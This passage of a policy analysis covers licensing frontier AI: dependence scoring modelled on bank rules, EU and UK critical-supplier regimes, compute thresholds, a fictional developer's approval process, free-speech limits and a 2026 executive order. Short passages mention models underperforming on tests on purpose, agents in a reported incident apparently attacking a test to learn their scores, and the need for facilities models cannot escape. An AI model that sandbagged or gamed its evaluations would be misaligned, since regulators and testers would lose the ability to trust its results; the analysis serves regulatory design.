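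Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 150 for interconnectedness, 100 for complexity and, because it handles so many payments, 900 for substitutability. The average is 330, but the Basel Committee caps substitutability at 500, which lowers the average to 250. Under the thresholds in the committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the bank would need extra capital worth 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets instead of 2 percent.

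The committee introduced the cap after finding that the category affected banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting more than it had intended. An AI authority should hesitate to copy the cap, because customers would be hurt most by the failure of a provider they cannot replace, and capping that part of the score could hide this risk.

Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cutoff. The committee expects them to override the score only in exceptional cases, with documented evidence about the effects of the bank's failure. The 2025 list had 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

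Because the Basel score uses market shares, it doesn't change when every company grows at the same rate. This is tolerable in banking, where the total exposures of the banks in the Basel sample grew by about 69 percent between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. AI use could grow much faster. If hospitals went from drafting 5 percent of their letters with AI to drafting 95 percent, and every provider kept its market share, the scores would stay the same even though an outage would do far more harm. An AI authority would therefore also need an absolute measure, such as the number of hospitals that would have to cancel appointments within a day of an outage.

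### Critical suppliers in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK already apply similar reasoning to the technology companies that serve banks and insurers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical. According to *DORA* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, they use four criteria, which are broadly how much a large-scale failure would affect financial services, how important the institutions that use the supplier are, how much those institutions rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it is to replace.

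The European supervisors identified candidates from the registers that financial companies keep of their contracts with technology suppliers, then assessed them with national authorities. A supplier could object in writing before the final decision. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes this process and announces the first designations, on November 18, 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists 19 designated providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

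In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the supplier's services, and how many and what types of financial companies use them. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* names the first four, which are subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The designations took effect on July 13, 2026. The law sets no maximum number of designations, and oversight covers only services to the financial sector, as National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* explains.

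No company that specializes in AI is on either list. PayTechLaw describes the EU group as mainly large cloud and platform providers, and all four companies designated in Britain are cloud and technology companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so some large developers already belong to corporate groups under this kind of oversight. In December 2026, UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the EU list. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, expected AI companies to meet the criteria in the future and said they were interested in the regime. Mondaq noted that a British parliamentary committee also thought that as financial companies use more AI, the government may need to designate particular AI firms.

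In the United States, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has recommended that the council of US financial regulators consider designating AI systems as systemically important if their failure could threaten financial stability (Kutler, 2024). A 2022 proposal in Congress would have designated the most important companies across all critical infrastructure, but lawmakers left it out of that year's defense bill (Kutler, 2024). The 2022 approach suits AI better, because a provider that no bank uses may still be essential to hospitals or water companies.

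Extending the method beyond finance would mean collecting data that nobody now has. Hospitals and city governments keep no common register of AI contracts like the one DORA requires of financial companies. Much of their dependence is also indirect. A hospital may buy a records program from a software company that sends every letter to another company's model, and the hospital may not know whose. The authority would have to make software companies report which models they use, and count the hospital as dependent on both the software company and the model's provider.

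### A scoring example for AI providers

Suppose an authority scored AI providers on four equally weighted measures, each a provider's percentage share of a national total. Paid use covers all paying customers, and critical infrastructure covers use by operators such as hospitals and power companies. For lack of substitutes, the total is the number of customers who would need more than a month to switch providers. Cross-border use covers services that providers in the country sell abroad. All the figures in this example are invented.

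| | Paid use | Critical infrastructure | Lack of substitutes | Cross-border use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 30 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Provider B | 4 | 20 | 35 | 1 | 15 |
| Unreleased dangerous model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Provider A's score is (30 + 45 + 25 + 20) ÷ 4 = 30, and Provider B's is (4 + 20 + 35 + 1) ÷ 4 = 15. If the authority required a license at a score of 10, both would need one. A 10 percent threshold based only on paid use would miss Provider B, although B supplies a fifth of the AI that critical infrastructure uses and has more locked-in customers than A does.

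The result depends on the weights. If paid use counted for 70 percent of the score and the other measures for 10 percent each, Provider A would still score 30, but Provider B would drop to 8.4 and not need a license. Equal weights are easy to explain, but there is no evidence that cross-border use matters as much to a country's resilience as use by its hospitals. A national authority might reasonably give cross-border use less weight than the Basel Committee does, since the committee is concerned with the global financial system.

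Averaging can also hide a high share on a single measure. A Provider C with shares of 1, 2, 36 and 0 percent would score 9.75 and need no license, even though it serves more than a third of all customers who cannot quickly switch. The authority could deal with this by requiring a license for any provider with more than, say, 30 percent on either of the middle two measures, whatever its average.

### Separate triggers for danger and dependence

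The unreleased model's score of 0 is correct, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Adding danger as a fifth, equally weighted category would not solve this. A model with 45 out of 100 for danger and no users would score 9 and fall below the threshold of 10, while Provider A would score 24 without having a dangerous model.

A law that aims to deal with both misuse and provider failure therefore needs two separate triggers, either of which should be enough to require a license. For danger, the authority could use training compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide which need a license. For dependence, it could use a score like the one above.

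| Case | Danger trigger | Dependence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A, if its newest model is also very good at hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Provider B, if it sells only an older, harmless model | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model with the same ability, which users run on their own computers | Yes | Usually no |
| A startup that sells a recipe chatbot to a few thousand people | No | No |

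Open-weight models usually don't meet the dependence trigger for a license because users have their own copies, which keep running if the developer closes. These users may still depend on whichever company rents them computers.

The two triggers also apply at different times. An authority can examine a dangerous model before its release and refuse permission without disrupting anyone. Dependence builds up after a provider starts selling, so a provider will usually have thousands of customers relying on it by the time it needs a license. If the authority then refused the license and made the provider stop, it would cause the failure that the law should prevent. The law could give such a provider time to comply, or set the threshold low enough that it has to apply before it becomes indispensable. DORA avoids the problem because designated suppliers come under oversight but don't need permission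 to keep operating. Anyone who wants to require licenses on the basis of dependence has to explain what the power to refuse them would add to that oversight.

### Gaming the line and moving it

Companies that want to avoid a license will look for ways to stay below the threshold, which can be very easy if it is based on training compute. The hypothetical developer above could cut its training data from 34 trillion tokens to 33 trillion, bringing the total down to 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Its model would be almost as capable and would fall outside the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. With a capability test, a developer could train the model to do badly at hacking and restore the ability later. Testers can look for the hidden ability by training the model further, but they may not find it. Splitting a company into subsidiaries to escape a size test would be harder, for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan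 gave.

A provider's efforts to avoid a dependence trigger can help the public. The Basel Committee raises its capital requirement in steps, partly to discourage banks from becoming more important to the financial system, and it publishes the figures banks need to work out how their decisions would affect their scores. An AI provider that lowered its score by making it easier for customers to move to a rival would reduce the harm its failure could cause. The authority would need to distinguish this from a change that lowers the score without reducing dependence, such as selling the same model through ten resellers that are each too small to count.

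The Basel steps also weaken the incentive to stay just below a line, because a bank that goes slightly over it has to hold only modestly more capital. A provider at 9.9 points would have much more reason to stay there if reaching 10 meant applying for a license and waiting for a decision. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by giving providers near the line lighter conditions.

Gains in efficiency would make a compute threshold less effective even if nobody tried to avoid it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate). The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. By the end, a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with fewer than 10²⁴, so a dangerous model could fall well below the threshold. If computing also became cheaper, more companies could afford to exceed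 10²⁶ operations for ordinary purposes, and the threshold would also cover harmless models.

Somebody has to be able to revise the definition of which providers and systems need a license. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it in a joint resolution. This would prevent an official from expanding the program without Congress's consent, but it could leave an outdated definition in force for years. The executive order gives the decision to the NSA director, who can act much faster, but because the benchmark is classified, outsiders have little chance to judge whether the decision is sensible. Anthropic proposed that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year and take advice from industry, academics and civil society, with court review and other checks on its discretion.

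The approval process in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill seems too slow for a training compute threshold. Congress could instead let a new threshold take effect unless it passes a joint resolution against it, as it can already do to block ordinary federal regulations. A dependence score needs new data every year but fewer changes to the rules. The Basel Committee has kept its cutoff of 130 points since the end of 2012, although it reviews the method every three years. An AI authority could keep its scoring formula unchanged for a similar period, as long as the absolute measure of dependence kept up with how much hospitals and other essential services were using AI.

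## What an applicant would have to show, and how the decision would be made

A provider that crosses a threshold has to apply for a license. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) contains one of the fullest proposals for examining such applications, adapted from the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft designs. Under this method, which Salvador calls approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product, and in some cases may not develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

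### One application from start to finish

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, plans to train a model that needs a license. No US law sets out the steps it would follow. The sequence below comes mainly from Salvador, and many of the examiners' criteria come from Anderljung and colleagues.

Larch first tells the authority about the planned training run and applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how capable the model will be at successive points in training. Larch may not start training until the authority's engineers agree that the estimates are plausible.

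The application also includes a risk assessment. Anderljung and colleagues want it to cover which dangerous abilities the model could have and how reliably it will do what its developer and users intend. The assessment should compare what people could do with the model to what they can already do without it. If anyone can find instructions for a weapon in a library, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Specialists in biology and computer security would examine the assessment. They could refuse the training run, or allow it only if Larch removed certain virology data from the training set. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 94 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before training.

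The security check matters because anyone who stole the parameters would use them without a license. Inspectors would find out which employees can access the parameters, how Larch screens them, and whether anyone would notice a very large file leaving the network. They might test this by trying to steal a dummy file. Salvador would have the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures before it authorizes training, so failing the security check would also stop the training run.

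Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers usually save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testing a checkpoint can reveal a dangerous ability while there is still time to stop training. If Larch predicted that its model would hack as well as a student, but a checkpoint hacks as well as a professional, the authority would learn both that the model is dangerous and that Larch's forecasts are unreliable. It could halt the run until Larch explained the difference.

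During training, the two sides also draw up what Salvador, following the FAA, calls a certification basis. The authority lists specific requirements for lawful release, and Larch proposes an experiment to test each one. One requirement might be that people with no training in biology get no further toward making a pathogen with the model than with a search engine. Larch could test this by giving two groups of volunteers a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, with one group using the model and the other a search engine. The authority can reject an experiment that is too easy. Agreeing on the requirements and experiments before the results arrive prevents Larch from picking flattering tests afterward and makes it harder for the authority to invent new demands for a company it dislikes.

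After training, Larch runs the experiments and the authority verifies them. Because the danger may lie in something nobody put on the list, the authority could also ask for a safety case, in which Larch has to argue that the evidence as a whole is enough. Larch would start with a claim, for example that offering the model through its own servers will not materially help anyone attack a power grid. The best support would be evidence that the model cannot help with such an attack. If tests show that it can, Larch has to argue that its safeguards keep users from getting that help, and support this with results from outsiders who spent weeks trying to defeat those safeguards. Larch might add that its monitoring would catch a successful attempt within an hour.

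Larch must also state its assumptions, for example that no user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. This assumption fails as soon as Larch publishes the parameters, so a safety case for hosted access does not support an open-weight release. Larch would have to write a separate safety case for that, probably relying on evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability altogether.

The applicant writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, so someone else has to look for weaknesses in it. Anderljung and colleagues say outside examiners need experience in drawing out a model's abilities, as much access as a customer would have, and enough time and money. A shallow audit that gives false assurance can be worse than no audit.

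The authority can then approve the release, approve it with restrictions or refuse it. Anderljung and colleagues think restrictions will often be the right answer. If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, Larch might release the model to a small group first. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes an evaluation period and staggered release to trusted institutions as the emerging American norm.

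The law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to block a new drug, after which the company could sell it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. An overworked FDA let unsafe drugs onto the market under the 1938 rule, whereas the 1962 rule causes it to delay good ones.

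If Larch succeeds, the authority issues what Salvador calls a deployment card, which sets the conditions for lawful use, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterward. The card might allow Larch to serve businesses whose identity it has checked, if it leaves its filters on and reports any newly discovered ability. On the day of release, the authority can compare the digital fingerprints of the released and tested models and stop the launch if they differ. Larch has to repeat the risk assessment if it later learns something important about the model, and can lose its permission if it breaks the conditions.

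### Why a license for release may come too late

Half of Larch's procedure takes place before the model is finished. Licensing only deployment would be simpler and closer to how most countries regulate medicines, but Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm.

They gave three reasons for licensing development. First, somebody may steal or leak a model before its release. Second, developers use models internally and show them to paid testers long before the official launch, so development and deployment are hard to separate. Third, a company may use a model to produce inventions or other intellectual property to sell, without ever intending to release the model widely. The Hugging Face incident three years later fits the second reason closely, since the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. A development license would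 also show the authority what developers are working on, so it could revise its rules sooner.

The Federal Select Agent Program is a precedent outside aviation. It requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins in the United States to register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything. A comparable license for AI development could require the holder to protect against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run.

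Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose excessive burdens. They reserved licensing for activities where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate. They also warned that rules on development could hinder research into making AI safer, and suggested subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

Early licensing creates its own enforcement problem. The first of five challenges Salvador lists is that a developer may deploy a model without permission, for instance inside the company. A public launch is easy to notice, but an authority needs inspectors, access to computer logs or a whistleblower to discover that a company's engineers have started using an unapproved model. Salvador recommends stronger whistleblower protection.

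### Four designs compared

Salvador concentrates on the developer and its model. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would license three kinds of company. Developers would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down. Cloud companies and data centers capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute license and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. A company that builds an application on a licensed model would need an application license and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one already licensed and did not add significant abilities.

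The compute license would cover even small facilities. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, and they would need to run continuously for more than three years to complete 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold presumably prevents a developer from dividing a large run among many small data centers, but it would also cover universities.

ControlAI would ban, with or without a license, AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that escapes its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI systems. Taken literally, the last of these bans would stop a developer from using one model to write software for training the next, which is now ordinary practice.

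The testing program that the Energy Department would run under the Hawley-Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a weak condition of entry. The bill sets no result that a model must achieve, so a developer could apparently take part, do badly, and still release its model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, would go much further and require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her National AI Charter framework of October 2026 combines features of national bank charters with federal testing before release, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026).

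Under the proposal described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Companies would also have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before releasing them. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

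| Design | Who applies | What the applicant has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador | Developers planning a training run above a large compute threshold | Forecasts and security before training, then an experiment for each requirement before release | A regulator, before training and again before release |
| ControlAI | Developers, large data centers and companies that build applications | Risk and shutdown plans, control over computing customers, or a declared purpose, depending on the license | An independent commission |
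| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Participation in federal testing | Nobody grants permission, but the Energy Department runs the tests |
| Jayapal's charter | Every AI company | Compliance with rules on safety, ownership, labor and data, plus test results for high-risk systems | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, the new authority for the rest |

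Jayapal's comparison with banking is weakest on the role of Congress. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an agency with specialist examiners, decides whether to charter a national bank. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures chartered companies one at a time, and complaints about favoritism helped persuade the states to adopt general laws open to any applicant. Members of Congress have no special ability to judge a safety case, and a company could lose a vote because its chief executive had offended the majority party. A deadlock over renewal could endanger a provider that hospitals depended on.

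The framework's requirements also go well beyond safety. An AI company could own infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between the two. Some applicants would therefore have to split up before anyone looked at their models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but at the end of that month Jayapal had not yet turned her framework into a bill.

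All four designs assume that outsiders can check what happens inside an AI company. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their claim is more plausible for security measures and records, where inspectors know what to look for, than for the limits of a model's abilities.

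### Two ways to be wrong

When tests are imperfect, a stricter licensing authority approves fewer dangerous systems but refuses or delays more safe ones.

Suppose developers submit 200 models over several years, of which 10 are dangerous (the numbers in this example are invented). A standard test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. A strict test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 40 percent of the safe ones. Each dangerous model that gets through does $20 billion of damage on average, and each wrongful refusal costs society $500 million in lost benefits.

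| | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 2 | 1 |
| Safe models refused | 19 | 76 |
| Damage from dangerous models | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of wrongful refusals | $9.5 billion | $38 billion |
| Total cost | $49.5 billion | $58 billion |

Without any test, all ten dangerous models would get through and do $200 billion of damage, so either test is far better than none. The standard test is better than the strict one here. The strict test stops one more dangerous model, which prevents $20 billion of damage on average, but it also wrongly refuses 57 more safe models, which costs $28.5 billion. If a dangerous model did more than $28.5 billion of damage on average, the strict test would be better. An authority worried about pandemics might therefore reasonably use a stricter test for biology than for ordinary fraud.

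Most refusals are mistakes even under the standard test, where 19 of the 27 models that fail are safe, because safe models are so much more common. Applicants therefore need a way to appeal. The table also leaves out the cost of delay. If waiting for a decision costs $100 million for each of the 171 safe models that pass the standard test, the total is $17.1 billion, nearly twice the cost of the wrongful refusals.

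Officials have more reason to fear approving a dangerous model than delaying a useful one. If a model they approved causes a disaster, everyone knows whom to blame, but a patient who would have benefited from a delayed model usually never finds out. The FDA's most famous success came in the early 1960s, when its medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which doctors later found to cause birth defects.

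Vague standards also push an authority toward refusal. In June 2026, after the Trump administration had restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay that he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he wrote that the government would always answer "no" as long as this was so. He was wrong about that, since the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that it did so through informal negotiations. The next applicant therefore could not learn from the outcome what to prove.

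Repeated refusals can also cause harm. Mint argues that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability that society had no time to adapt to. Defenders also need access to the models. Anthropic let companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software before the public had access. A regulator that can grant limited permission is more likely to avoid both wrong approvals and wrong refusals than one that can only approve or refuse.

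### Whether the tests predict harm

The case for copying drug approval rests on its history. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its taste, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. A simple toxicity test would have prevented the disaster, and a law passed the following year required companies to submit evidence of safety.

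Drug trials work because the patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug later, and every pill contains the same molecule. Statisticians can also calculate how much reassurance a clean result gives. If a drug causes a certain serious reaction with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 patients take the drug and none has the reaction, researchers can be 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in a thousand.

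The same calculation is unreliable when somebody is trying to cause the harm. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get bomb-making instructions from a model and all of them fail, more than one in a thousand later attempts could still succeed. Attackers can study the tests and learn from one another, and once somebody finds a method that works, thousands can repeat it.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a license that depends on the results. They doubt that simply copying the FDA's approval system would suit frontier AI, because the product is hard to define and nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, which may spread from one system or user to others. Several companies may also share the work of building, adapting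 and running a model, whereas a drug usually has one sponsor who answers for it. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that methods for testing dangerous abilities were at an early stage. They wanted tests that gave different examiners the same result, relied less on personal judgment, and strongly indicated whether a model had the ability in question. By late 2026, testers had much more evidence of danger. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But more alarming results do not make a reassuring result reliable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by governments or third parties. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, replied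 that, by Amodei's own account, the measurements needed to block models above a certain level were still in development (Business Standard, *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*).

The Hugging Face incident showed a further difficulty, one that drug trials do not have. The agents apparently attacked to learn how the test would score them. An authority would therefore need to check whether a model had earned its score or had found a way around the test, and it would have to run dangerous tests in facilities that the model could not escape.

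A test can prove that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network. Failing the test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little computing time or the wrong instructions, or it may have done badly on purpose. An authority therefore has better grounds for refusing a model that shows a dangerous ability than for certifying that a model lacks one. When a developer argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous, the authority should allow a wide margin between what the tests found and what would cause harm, and it should consider what would happen if the model were retrained or given better tools.

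### Finding people who can judge the evidence

Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise is open to capture, meaning it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

In the United States, the obvious place for the experts is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that already evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making it the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects that OpenAI's plan reads like a list of duties but depends on steps that someone would have to complete first. This is also true of its evaluations of severe risks, which require, among other things, enough staff who can carry them out.

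According to Ball, a man who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic was hired to run CAISI in 2026, and senior officials fired him within days. The other employees were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed the announcement of Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. He had worked in the same White House, so he knows it but may also have old quarrels there. If he is right, CAISI's problems were political as well as financial, and a larger budget alone would not have solved them.

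The agency would also have trouble hiring experienced researchers, because the ordinary federal pay scale ends at roughly $200,000 a year and AI companies pay several times as much. Congress has exempted bank regulators from that scale and could do the same for an AI authority, but an agency is still unlikely to match the shares a frontier developer can offer. ControlAI and Jayapal would both fund their regulators with fees from the companies. This would protect the agency from budget cuts but make it dependent on a few large developers. If five companies funded it equally (a hypothetical number), losing one would cut its income by a fifth, and its managers might be reluctant to let that happen.

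Citizenship also limits who the authority could hire. Ball estimates in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers. Few of them could get the security clearance that classified tests require. An authority that relied on secret benchmarks might therefore lose up to half of the best-qualified candidates, regardless of salary.

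Some of the remedies work against one another. Anderljung and colleagues suggest making former regulators wait before working for companies they regulated, rotating roles inside the agency, and using independent experts more widely. A waiting period reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but a 30-year-old engineer may refuse to join the agency if leaving means two years out of the field.

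Others would move part of the work outside the civil service. Amodei proposes that evaluators from the government, or from private organizations it licenses, work inside each AI company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could pay market salaries. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want Congress to create a new expert agency with powers over the wider technology industry.

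Some steps of Larch's application are harder to staff than others. The government already employs people who inspect secure facilities, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have scientists with clearances who understand weapons. People who can get the most out of an unfamiliar model and recognize when it is cheating are rare. A law could begin with the security check, while the regulator hires for the other steps and researchers improve the tests. A regulator that had to judge safety cases without people skilled at testing models would be guessing, and would probably favor whichever decision drew fewer complaints from its critics.

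### Whether free-speech law allows a license

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech or publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterward. Requiring a license to release a model also restricts the release in advance. If the release counts as speech, the government will have to meet a much harder test in court than it does when it licenses airlines.

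Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech, and older cases about computer code reached different results. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

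Publishing parameters resembles both cases. A developer can say that it is sharing research with other scientists, as Bernstein wanted to. But people can read source code, while a model's parameters are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader and are useful mainly for running the model, so the DVD case seems closer. Applying a license only to models able to design pathogens or break into networks would help the government's case, because the license would regulate a function. A license that took account of a chatbot's political opinions would almost certainly fail in court.

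Requiring a licence to offer access could also restrict customers' speech, because they use the service to write, research and argue. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that developing and using AI involve many kinds of protected expression. It warns that an administration with vague powers could punish a company whose model it considers "too woke". This is a serious objection to broad discretion, but a weaker one to a narrow, published test for hacking ability. Even a narrow test could delay a service that millions of people use for lawful speech.

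Training is the furthest from speech, since running computers in a data center is conduct. Developers would reply that nobody can publish a model without first training it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used, so the government can't always avoid the First Amendment by regulating a step that comes before publication. Requiring a license to train a dangerous model would still be easier to defend than requiring one to write about it. Research papers are clearly protected, and a rule that made scientists get permission before describing a training method would need an exceptionally strong justification.

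If a court did treat the license as a restraint on speech, the procedure would matter as much as the purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system, holding that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film and carry the burden of proof there. AI licensing conflicts with this rule because its main feature is that the applicant must prove its model safe. Later decisions are more lenient toward permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court allowed a city to require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* procedure, as long as officials had adequate standards to follow and courts could review their decisions.

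Some of these designs would survive a court challenge better than others. Anthropic's draft bill follows *Freedman* most closely. The Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts. Because the government would have to prove the danger, this is hardly a license. Salvador's scheme keeps the burden of proof on the developer but sets out the requirements in writing, which would help if a court accepted that they concern only what the model can do.

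Jayapal's framework would be harder to defend if a court treated AI services as speech, because a large company would have to wait for a vote in Congress. Congress has no deadline and need not give reasons, and no judge can order it to pass a law. The Trump administration's informal controls have a similar weakness, because a company can't show a court that officials misapplied a standard it has never seen. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

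National security strengthens the government's position, but perhaps not for long. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information. A court might likewise uphold an order against publishing a model that could help design a pathogen, until someone abroad released an equally capable model.

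## How close existing rules and bills come to a license

By early December 2026 the United States had no law requiring a license to release a frontier model, but several rules and bills had some of a license's features. A license has four features: the company needs permission in advance, it must meet continuing conditions, the authority can inspect the company, and it can withdraw the permission.

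The simplest test for permission is whether a company breaks the law by releasing a model without waiting for an answer. Inspection means that officials, or outsiders who must report to them, can examine the model and the company's records themselves instead of relying on the company's own account.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the classified tests described earlier. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to the text in the Federal Register. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

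The order gives officials access for up to 30 days before a developer releases its model to selected partners, but press accounts often shorten this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described access for up to 30 days "before release" and mentioned release to the public. The two versions can put the start of testing several weeks apart. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to selected partners on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the order, officials could start testing on about September 1. Under the shortened version, they could start on about October 16, after the partners had been using the model for two weeks.

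The stage with trusted partners is meant to make society more resilient. The order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These operators could then repair their software before the public gets the model. But the review would also require the government to collect sensitive details about the most capable models in one place. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could make federal systems a target.

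Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This limits what officials can do under that section but does not stop them from using other laws to hold back a model. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that felt forced into the review could not sue under Section 3(c). It would have to show that the government had broken some other law.

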